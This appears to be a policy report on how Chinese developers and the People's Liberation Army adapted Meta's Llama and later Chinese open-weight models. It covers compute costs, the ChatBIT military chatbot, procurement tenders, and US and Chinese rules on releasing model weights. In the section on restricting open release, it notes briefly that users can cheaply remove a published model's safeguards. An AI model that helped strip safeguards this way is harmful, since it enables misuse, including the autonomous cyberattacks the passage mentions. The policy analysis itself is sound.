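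These scores were respectable for such a cheap project, but well below the best. In June 2023 GPT-4 led the C-Eval ranking with 68.7, and ChatGPT had 54.4. InternLM, a Chinese model with 104 billion parameters, had 62.7. ChatGLM-6B, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu, scored 38.9 with fewer parameters than the smallest Llama. A gap of two or three points means little, since Cui and colleagues raised one of their own models' scores by almost six points just by changing how they asked the questions. InternLM's lead over the adapted Llama models is too large to explain that way, so Chinese developers with enough chips to pretrain could already do much better than those adapting Llama.

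### What adaptation saves and what it cannot add

For the 33-billion-parameter model, the rule of thumb for training gives:

6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations

Meta's original pretraining took about 2.8 × 10²³ operations, so the Chinese training stage used around 0.3 per cent as much compute, or somewhat less because of LoRA. A community of Chinese Llama users went further with Atom-7B, a model based on Llama 2. According to the project's GitHub page, its Chinese training data had reached 100 billion tokens by September 2023, or 5 per cent of the 2 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 2. At the speed Meta reported, one full pass over the data would take about 9,200 A100 chip-hours, or four days on 100 chips.

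Almost any laboratory could afford to adapt a model at these prices. Researchers linked to China's military also adapted a Llama model into a system called ChatBIT.

Cui and colleagues ran a second test that gives a better idea of the method's strengths and limits. They gave their models 200 tasks and had GPT-4 mark the answers, with some checking by hand. The 33-billion-parameter model was trained on only 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, yet it scored 84.5 out of 100 on numerical reasoning and 84.0 on coding. The 13-billion-parameter model, trained on 120 gigabytes, scored 61.5 and 67.5. The smaller model scored higher on writing letters and articles, with 86.5 against 79.0.

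One question was whether a kilogram of cotton or a kilogram of iron is heavier. Both smaller models answered that the cotton was lighter, and only the largest got it right. The 13-billion-parameter model gave 21 as the next number after 1, 4, 9 and 16.

Training on Chinese text improved the models' written Chinese, while their ability to reason seems to have come mostly from Llama. Cui and colleagues suggest that reasoning and coding depend relatively little on language and so carry over from English. The test had only 200 tasks, scored by another model, so it is weak evidence for small differences, but a gap of more than 20 points in arithmetic is hard to dismiss.

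A developer who adapts a model therefore inherits most of its limits. Continued pretraining can teach the model new facts and a new language, but a few billion tokens will not make up for a weak base model. The developer has to wait for someone to release a stronger one.

When Meta released Llama 2, Cui and colleagues adapted it too, with mostly the same settings. Before instruction fine-tuning, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 38.0 on C-Eval, about ten points more than its predecessor. After fine-tuning, it scored 42.6 and its predecessor 41.5, so most of the advantage had disappeared, at least on this test.

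A company also learns little about pretraining by adapting an existing model, because it does not have to collect trillions of tokens, keep thousands of chips running together for weeks or work out why a large run has failed. It would need those skills if foreign models were no longer available.

### The warning to Li Qiang

Premier Li Qiang heard about this dependence in March 2024, when he visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute. State television broadcast some of the slides from a presentation there. According to the South China Morning Post, the slides included a warning of "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" because most Chinese language models were built on Llama. Another problem listed was that China's dozens of home-grown chips belonged to incompatible families, which made training a model with 100 billion parameters "very unstable".

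Many accounts attribute the warning to the academy itself. Mendoza (2024), for example, wrote in *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* that the academy's researchers had warned Li. The original report does not establish this, because the broadcast did not name the presentation's author and the slides carried the logo of Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The company confirmed only that it had been present, and added that it had already built a model with about 100 billion parameters.

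If the slides were Zhipu's, the company stood to benefit from the warning, though the warning may still have been accurate. Zhipu had released its own large model, GLM-130B, before Llama existed, so a premier worried about Llama had reason to support Zhipu.

China had more than 200 language models at the time, many of them from small firms and laboratories that could not afford pretraining. Most of them may well have started from Llama. But the reported slides gave no count, and several of the strongest Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie, had been pretrained in China. The phrase "built on Llama" is also ambiguous, as a dispute over another Chinese model had shown a few weeks earlier.

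### The dispute over Yi-34B

The New York Times reported on 21 February 2024 that some of the technology in Yi-34B, a model from the Beijing start-up 01.AI, came from Meta's Llama. The start-up had "built on Meta's technology, training its system with new data", according to the version of the article in The Japan Times. Yi-34B had topped a ranking of open models in November 2023, when 01.AI was eight months old and worth $1 billion. The company's founder, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had presented the model as an alternative to Llama.

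Most readers would take this to mean that 01.AI had downloaded Llama's weights and trained them further, as Cui and colleagues had. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that has trained its own open models, replied that the reporters had misread an online discussion. A user of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had asked 01.AI to give two components of Yi-34B the names Meta had used, so that other people's software, which relied on those names, could run Yi without changes.

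The request made sense because the two models had nearly the same design. But a design specifies only how many matrices a model has and how they connect, so two companies can use the same design and end up with entirely different weights.

EleutherAI argued that Llama's design was not really Meta's. Researchers at Google had published two of its main components, and the method it uses to track word order was introduced in 2021 by a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology. Meta had not released Llama 2's training data or training code, so 01.AI had to produce its own.

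01.AI published its technical report two weeks after the newspaper story. According to *Yi* (2024), the company pretrained the model from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. Training a 34-billion-parameter model on that much data takes about 6.3 × 10²³ operations, more than seven times as many as the smallest Llama 2 model required. If the account is accurate, 01.AI saved some design work but still had to do all the pretraining itself.

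The company had an obvious reason to give this account, but the published models can be used to partly check it. Yi-34B has a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, twice Llama's, and its layers are 7,168 numbers wide. Meta's closest general-purpose model in size, the 33-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, has layers 6,656 wide. Because the matrices differ in size, 01.AI could not simply have copied the weights. This check is less useful for the smaller Yi-6B, which has the same width and number of layers as the smallest Llama, though its vocabulary and some of its matrices differ.

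The evidence on the weights favours EleutherAI. But EleutherAI overstates its case when it argues that Yi is no more built on Llama 2 than on models that were never released, such as Google's PaLM. 01.AI states in its report that it based its code on Llama's implementation, and nobody outside Google could have started from PaLM's code. The newspaper was right that some of the technology came from Llama, but its description of what 01.AI did next was misleading.

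The same confusion could affect any count of Chinese models "built on Llama". If the count in the slides shown to Li included every model with Llama's design, it would contain models that Chinese companies had pretrained at full cost.

### DeepSeek's Llama models

DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama models in January 2025 to show that the reasoning ability of its R1 model would carry over to smaller models that other people could run. It did not need the Llama models for its own service because it already had R1, which was built on V3 and was much stronger.

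*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. DeepSeek had a partly trained R1 write several solutions to each of many problems, and kept only the correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, for a total of 804,745. Three-quarters of all the examples were mathematics or code. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, because the solutions included the reasoning, and totaled about 4.3 billion tokens. Producing them took about 5,000 chip-hours.

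DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing models on the examples, going through the set two or three times. Four were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the other two were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Fine-tuning the larger Llama took at most 13 billion tokens and about 5 × 10²¹ operations. Meta had pretrained that generation of models on around 15 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek added less than 0.1 per cent to that total.

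The table gives results, in per cent, on a US school mathematics competition (AIME 2024), difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). DeepSeek reported the figures. Those for o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, come from the model card DeepSeek published with the release.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on R1's outputs | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
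| Qwen 7B, fine-tuned on R1's outputs | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned on R1's outputs | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 63.6 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama beat o1-mini on all three tests but scored lower on a fourth, the Codeforces programming contests, with a rating of 1,633 against 1,820. GPT-4o, which does not write out long reasoning before it answers, scored far lower in mathematics.

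Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B*, an independent evaluation, gives the model 56 per cent on GPQA Diamond, nine points below DeepSeek's figure. The difference probably lies in how the testers ran the questions, because Epoch AI's score for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about ten points lower than the one in DeepSeek's comparison, and the two models were level in both sets of results. DeepSeek's Llama did far better than Claude in mathematics, scoring 51 per cent to Claude's 8 per cent when Epoch AI tested them on a mock version of AIME.

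Cui and colleagues had added Chinese-language ability to a US model that already had general ability, while DeepSeek added reasoning that a Chinese model had learned. DeepSeek's results also suggest that Meta's weights no longer offered a special advantage, because the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters roughly matched the Llama model with 70 billion and would need less than half the computation to serve. The comparison of the two small models is less fair, because that version of Qwen had already specialised in mathematics.

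Neither Llama model fine-tuned on R1's answers reached R1's scores, but this method still worked much better than having a small model learn by trial and error. DeepSeek put the 32-billion-parameter Qwen through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without R1's answers, and the model scored only 47.0 per cent on AIME. Guo and colleagues concluded that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which take a lot of chips.

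DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. The Qwen models it had chosen came with similarly loose terms, but the two Llama models were still subject to Meta's own licences. A Chinese company choosing a base model in 2025 could avoid Meta's terms by starting from Qwen.

### US weights since 2025

US companies have continued to publish weights. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Google makes the Gemma series and Nvidia makes Nemotron. Chinese developers adapt some US models, usually for specialised purposes. Early in 2025 Xiaomi continued the pretraining of Gemma 2 to make GemmaX2, which translates between 28 languages. That July Skywork released models for grading other models' answers during training, some based on Llama 3 and others on Qwen3.

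Prominent Chinese adaptations of gpt-oss or Nemotron are harder to find. The companies behind China's leading models of 2026, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, all pretrain their own. Smaller developers can start from those companies' open models, which already handle Chinese well and need no new vocabulary.

Chinese developers thus seem to have gone from commonly adapting US weights to build chatbots in 2023 to adapting them occasionally for particular jobs. How often they still do so is uncertain, because counts of public models miss private use. A company can download gpt-oss, fine-tune it on its own documents and use it internally without publishing anything.

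## Military use of adapted US models and US rules on releasing weights

The cheap methods used to adapt Llama to Chinese also suited the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The best-documented case is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. It became widely known on 1 November 2024, when Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reported on it.

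### ChatBIT

The developers had already described ChatBIT that June in a Chinese defence journal article, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). Three of its six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University and two at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The developers wrote that existing language models invented too many facts to be trusted with open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on them.

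Accounts differ on which version of Llama the Chinese researchers used. In the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out. Zhang and colleagues name the original LLaMA-13B. By the time their article appeared, Meta had released two newer generations of Llama.

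The training would have cost very little. If each record averaged 500 tokens and the developers went through the set three times, the rule of thumb gives:

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

One A100 chip could do that in about 26 hours at the speed Meta reported for Llama 2. The token count and the number of passes are guesses, but even ten times as much work would take a handful of chips only a few days, so chip controls cannot prevent a project of this size.

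Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that US university researchers had made from the same Llama model. They used BLEU, which measures how much of a model's wording also appears in a reference answer, and ROUGE, which mainly measures how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces. ChatBIT's BLEU score was 2.4 points higher than Vicuna's, and its three ROUGE scores were 1.6 to 3.2 points higher. Neither score measures factual accuracy, and fine-tuning on military dialogue could raise both just by making the model write more like the reference answers, so they are poor evidence that ChatBIT makes up less information.

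Cheung's Jamestown study, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), adds two examples from the article. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described the lab's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. ChatBIT also gave a fuller explanation of a Chinese method for evaluating weapons.

Both 2024 reports overstate the comparison by putting the rival model, Vicuna, at roughly 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance. Vicuna's developers had claimed about 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT, a weaker model, and had used GPT-4 only as the judge.

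Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, told Reuters that the 100,000 records used to fine-tune ChatBIT were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Those trillions of tokens are used in pretraining, which Meta had already done for ChatBIT's developers. But ChatBIT's fine-tuning set was also small compared with the at least 2 million instruction pairs that Cui and colleagues used for their Chinese Llama models.

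The developers intended ChatBIT for intelligence analysis and hoped to extend it to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. According to Cheung, they considered it ready to answer military questions and support operations. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service, and no evidence has emerged that the PLA did.

### Other military and police research

Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 in simulated air combat. The model chose the general settings for jamming enemy radar, and agents trained by trial and error made the rapid adjustments. Cheung reports that this raised the agents' reward scores, the simulator's ratings of their choices, by about 25 to 31 per cent. The gain would carry over to real aircraft only if the simulator was realistic.

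Researchers at an institute of the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control computer-generated forces, the simulated units that soldiers train against. Police researchers studied using Llama to summarise incident reports and sort cases, including in Yueqing, Zhejiang province. Cheung calls some of this work "deployed" in a heading, but the text under it describes studies and simulations.

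Recorded Future (2025), a US security company, judged in mid-2025 that the Chinese military and defence industry were very likely using models from Meta and OpenAI as well as from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. Purchasing records give a better idea of how much they used the US models relative to the Chinese ones.

### What military buyers ask for

Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) found dozens of documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools within six months, a small number for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

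The table gives examples from two later accounts. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents published over three years. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises records that two committees of the US House of Representatives published in November.

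| Date | What the military unit wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models to run and adapt on an office network | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A training range for cyber operations | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing and flight-path analysis | DeepSeek |
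| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on an isolated network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

None of these requests names Llama. Military buyers seem to have turned first to DeepSeek and then, by 2026, to a wider range of Chinese models. Open weights suit them because a unit can run the model on a network with no internet connection.

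The PLA laboratory that requested "DeepSeek-70B" in May 2025 was probably still asking for a model built on Meta's weights. DeepSeek has released only one model of that size, a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on R1's answers, so the request almost certainly refers to that model.

Procurement records also show only what a unit wanted to buy, and only if it advertised the purchase. McFaul and Bresnick note that many of the documents require domestic technology, which would discourage a buyer from naming an American model. A researcher who downloads Llama for free has no reason to issue a tender. Some military researchers still rely on closed US models for training data, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

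The records also do not establish that the PLA depends on Chinese models in operations. The House committees identified no live operation in which it had used DeepSeek, and Jamestown Foundation called adoption "nascent" in 2025. Experts at a PLA artillery academy warned that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. They still considered it better suited to small drones than R1, mistakenly believing it was more compact. R1 is built on V3 and has the same number of parameters, so at least some of this military literature is based on a poor understanding of the models.

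### Meta's licence

Meta's terms forbid using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the acceptable use policy, but she did not say what Meta could do about it.

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, making an exception to its ban on military use. It later extended the offer to allied governments. Meta's terms can now permit a military use by an American contractor that they forbid for a Chinese one.

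Meta has no technical means of enforcing Llama's licence. The developer of a closed model can monitor customers' requests and close their accounts, but anyone who has Llama's weights can run them on a computer with no internet connection, where Meta cannot see how they are used. Meta can revoke the licence, but the weights will still work.

To enforce the terms, Meta would have to discover the breach and then sue. It learned of ChatBIT because the developers published an article, and it would be unlikely to win a case against a military academy in a Chinese court. The first Llama was even harder to control. Meta had offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use, but copies leaked online about a week later, and people who downloaded them had never agreed to Meta's terms. Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". They probably still influence companies with customers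 or assets in the United States, which Meta could realistically sue.

### The US control on closed weights

The US government came closest to controlling model weights in January 2025, when the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion set chip quotas and created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sending these weights abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies.

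BIS exempted any model whose weights were already public. It judged that the economic and social benefits of open release "currently outweigh the risks". The exemption also followed a long-standing principle that US export law generally does not control information anyone can obtain. A licence requirement for publication might also have failed in court. In the 1990s, US judges treated encryption source code as protected speech, though no court has settled whether model weights are also protected.

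BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. An adversary has no reason to steal a model if it can download a better one. Each stronger open release would thus have narrowed the control on closed models.

The threshold was far above the computing used in the ChatBIT case. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama on 1 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.8 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. Even the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, just over a third of the threshold. Meta could therefore have released every Llama model it had published by then even if the rule had not exempted published weights.

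The control never took practical effect, because the Trump administration abandoned the framework two days before companies had to start complying. The remote access rule of November 2026 formally removed the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster. The removal probably changed little, because developers of the best closed models already have strong commercial reasons to guard their weights.

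### Whether to restrict open release

Supporters of restrictions point out that if a model turns out to be dangerous after its weights are published, the developer can remove it from its own website but cannot recall existing copies. Users can also remove the safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House's China committee, says that doing this to Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees describe that model as able to build complete cyberattacks on its own. An American model of similar ability would have the same weakness, and a hostile army could adapt it as cheaply as ChatBIT's developers adapted Llama.

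ChatBIT adds little to this case because it was a small chatbot with modest scores and no known users. But it shows that a military institute will use a foreign model when one is available and that a licence will not stop it, which matters more as open models improve.

Opponents answer that the PLA has other models to choose from. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters in 2024 that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". Chinese companies have since released open-weight models of their own. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, more than for any other family of models. If US companies stopped publishing weights, the PLA could keep using the models its tenders already name, while businesses and researchers elsewhere would have fewer alternatives to Chinese models. If China later limited the release of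 its models abroad, the PLA would still have access to them.

The House committees partly agree. They regard Chinese open models as a security threat and recommend building an American alternative, because they found no US open-weight model that competes on both price and performance. McFaul and Bresnick would restrict chips instead. DeepSeek trained its models on US-designed hardware and the PLA now requests those models, so they argue that limiting Chinese companies' compute will eventually limit the military too. Restricting chips could at least slow the development of new Chinese models, which banning American releases could not do.

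The central question in this disagreement is how much a new release adds to what is already available. BIS applied that test when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, and the same test works for open releases. Blocking an American model would deny the PLA very little if the model were no better than the latest Qwen or DeepSeek, but it could deny the PLA something important if the model were clearly ahead of every Chinese open model, at least until Chinese developers caught up.

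## The shift to Chinese base models and open release

At the start of 2024, developers who wanted free weights usually chose a model from Meta or the French company Mistral. By 2026, most new adapted models on Hugging Face were built on Alibaba's Qwen. *The ATOM Report*, by Lambert and Brand, documents the change across about 1,500 open language models published since ChatGPT.

### When Chinese models moved ahead

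Lambert and Brand count downloads and derivatives. A download is any request for a model's files, whether by a person or a program. A derivative is an adapted model whose uploader has named the original. They leave out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to run on a home computer. They assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, American models had led Chinese ones by 177 million to 97 million. Chinese models were the starting point for 10 per cent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 per cent in February 2026. Qwen alone accounted for 69 per cent, while Llama had 11 per cent, down from a peak of 44 per cent in August 2024.

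| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Alibaba releases Qwen2.5, which starts Qwen's lasting rise among derivatives |
| December 2024 | The best Chinese open model passes the best American one on Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them |
| From May 2025 | Qwen accounts for at least 40 per cent of new derivatives |
| Late July 2025 | Total downloads of Chinese models pass those of American ones |
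| September 2025 | Qwen's total downloads pass Llama's |
| January 2026 | Chinese models reach 73 per cent of open-model use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models |

Chinese models led on Arena about seven months before they led in downloads, so many developers probably switched because the models were better. Cumulative downloads also lag behind current use, because Llama's total included downloads from earlier years. Meta's releases made the switch easier. Llama had 37 per cent of open-model use on OpenRouter in January 2025. By August, four months after Meta released Llama 4, no Llama model was among the ten most-used open models there.

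### What the counts miss

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads. They are cheap to run, and automated software tests download them repeatedly. By May 2026, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images had 206.8 million downloads, eight times as many as the far more influential DeepSeek-R1. Download counts can also greatly understate use. A company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one download, and Lambert and Brand do not count downloads from Chinese sites such as ModelScope.

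The figures from before and after the summer of 2025 are not strictly comparable. For the earlier period, Lambert and Brand used Hugging Face's records for six leading developers and removed unexplained spikes. For the later period, they collected data on every developer and left the spikes in. Some of the steep growth since then may come from these changes in method.

US models are still the most downloaded in some size classes. In May 2026 the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models had 37.8 million downloads, six times as many as any other model in its size class. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct remained the most downloaded model of about its size.

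Scientific papers provide a measure of model use that does not depend on downloads. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for research that used a language model rather than just mentioning one. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single model family, 22.0 per cent used Qwen and 8.6 per cent used Llama.

Chinese models have displaced American ones much more thoroughly in Chinese research than elsewhere, a difference that the averages and worldwide download totals do not show. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, and 15.0 per cent used another open model. For papers with no visible link to China, the shares were 9.2 and 18.5 per cent. Papers in this second group that relied on one open model family were thus twice as likely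 to use a non-Chinese one.

### Whether US controls caused the shift

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for a response to US policy. Developers "fork" a project when they copy it, often to change it. The researchers counted forks in the five weeks before and after four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export-control rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

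Forks of language-model projects in the group the study associates with China rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week compared with the week before each event, while those in the US group rose by 0.012. Jin and colleagues, who also tracked other kinds of software for comparison, describe the pattern as consistent with Chinese developers turning to AI that they can run and modify themselves.

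The study assigned each fork to China or the United States using only the hour of day, and counted everything up to 17:59 as Chinese. GitHub records times in Coordinated Universal Time. If the study used those times, its Chinese hours run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, but they also cover the whole European working day and the morning in New York. The Chinese period is three times as long as the American one, so an equal rise everywhere would look roughly three times as large in the Chinese group. That difference in length could not explain a twelvefold gap by itself, but it makes the figure hard to interpret.

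Other events also fell within the study's windows. The week before the October 2022 rule was China's National Day holiday, so forks would probably have risen the next week even without the rule. The comparison with other software should remove some of this effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 do not include that correction. DeepSeek's release of V3 a few weeks after the December 2024 rule gave developers another reason to fork language-model projects.

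A fork also may not involve a Chinese model. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers copied many American projects, including Llama. Their results may therefore show that US policy increased interest in open models, but not that it moved Chinese developers from Llama to Qwen. Better Chinese models seem a more direct explanation for that move, and the controls could have contributed by encouraging Chinese companies to publish them.

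### Why companies short of chips give models away

When a company publishes a model's weights, others can pay to run it. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a shortage of chips makes it hard to serve users while training the next model. Once the weights are public, cloud companies anywhere can offer the model on their own hardware, including Nvidia chips that the developer could not buy. The developer gains users without needing more chips, but loses much of the income. Moonshot, and later Alibaba, tried to recover some of it by asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

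Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but reversed that policy after DeepSeek released R1. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview in which Z.ai's product director, Li Zixuan, explained why: "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." Li added that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's online service, so Z.ai had to publish its weights to reach them.

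Outside developers can also improve a published model at their own expense. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official US and Chinese releases with 1,792 models that others had adapted from them. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. Choosing the best of many versions exaggerates their advantage, which was also smaller for larger models. Few outsiders can afford to adapt a flagship with more than a trillion parameters, so outside improvements probably save the original developer little at the frontier.

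Published weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Cheung and Wang argue that Huawei and its competitors can tune their chips and software to a widely used model without its developer's cooperation. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program its chips. Liang also said production capacity was still a constraint, and better software does not increase that capacity.

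Open weights also appeal to users because a foreign company or government cannot switch off a model that runs on the user's own computers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop offering its two most advanced models to foreigners, and the company suspended them for everyone until July. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Z.ai used the episode to promote its new open model, GLM-5.2, writing that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 per cent in a day.

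Companies with more computing power, such as ByteDance and Alibaba, need outside hosts less and can more easily keep models closed. Alibaba offered the strongest Qwen3.6 model only through its own service, then published the weights of its top model again with Qwen3.8. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted full release and managers who wanted the revenue. A shortage of chips is only one reason to release weights, since Meta published Llama when it had far more chips than any Chinese developer.

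### Official support for open source

Chinese policy favoured open source before the chip controls. Jin and colleagues trace this policy to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, which encouraged open and collaborative innovation. The Five-Year Plan that began in 2021 supported open-source communities and the sharing of software, hardware designs and data. The controls then gave the government another reason to continue the policy. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem" in its "AI Plus" plan.

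Open models have since become part of China's diplomacy. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries gain access to AI. The Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin, whom Cheung and Wang cite, expects that countries adopting Chinese models will also accept Chinese technical standards. Singapore's national AI programme has already built a model on Qwen.

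Xi Jinping called for more open source in a speech at the Shanghai conference where the organisation was founded, but he also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster therefore warns against reading the speech as unconditional support for open source. Chinese leaders have long paired development with security, and Webster thinks they have not yet decided how to balance the two for open models.

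### American companies that use Chinese weights

American companies now adapt Chinese models much as Chinese developers once adapted Llama. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Nvidia made its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models that July by fine-tuning Qwen2.5, another Chinese model, on answers from R1. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

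Other companies run Chinese models without publishing anything. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent, and called the model fast and cheap. Low prices are an obvious attraction. According to Gordon, a million tokens of output from DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 in June 2026, compared with $50 for Anthropic's more capable Fable 5.

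It is unclear how common such use is. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often mention Chinese models in their papers, though somewhat less often than American ones. Chinese models hardly appear in US patents, and they suggest that companies leave them out for legal and political reasons. Publication delays may explain much of the difference between papers and patents. The US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so an application filed when R1 came out in January 2025 would not have appeared until July 2026.

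### Beijing's proposed limits on release

Chinese scholars have proposed restricting the release of powerful models. At a meeting held by a court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested sorting AI technology into three tiers. Developers would only have to notify regulators about basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology central to national security would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Cheung and Wang judge that the tiered approach was gaining support, but in August it was still a proposal.

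The Chinese government was considering its own restrictions. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that the Ministry of Commerce had spent a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on foreign access. The talks covered both open and closed models, according to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), but any limits might apply only to future models or never take effect. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 later that month.

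Formal rules followed on 16 October, when China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It included a draft, open for public comment until 15 November, that would add 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. With immediate effect and until the final list comes into force, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must provide details such as the recipient, the purpose and the expected price, but the announcement includes no requirement to wait for approval.

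The draft would treat open release leniently. In answers to journalists, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry said that companies publishing AI technology as open source would receive licences almost automatically, and that technology already in the public domain would need none. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. A company would normally need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers, and could face closer scrutiny for this than for releasing the weights openly.

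Some technologies would face a complete export ban, which presumably also rules out publishing them. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The ministry's answers add AI systems that generate malicious code. This category could cover ordinary models, because a model that is good at programming may also be good at writing malware. Whether it does would depend largely on the technical definition in the final list.

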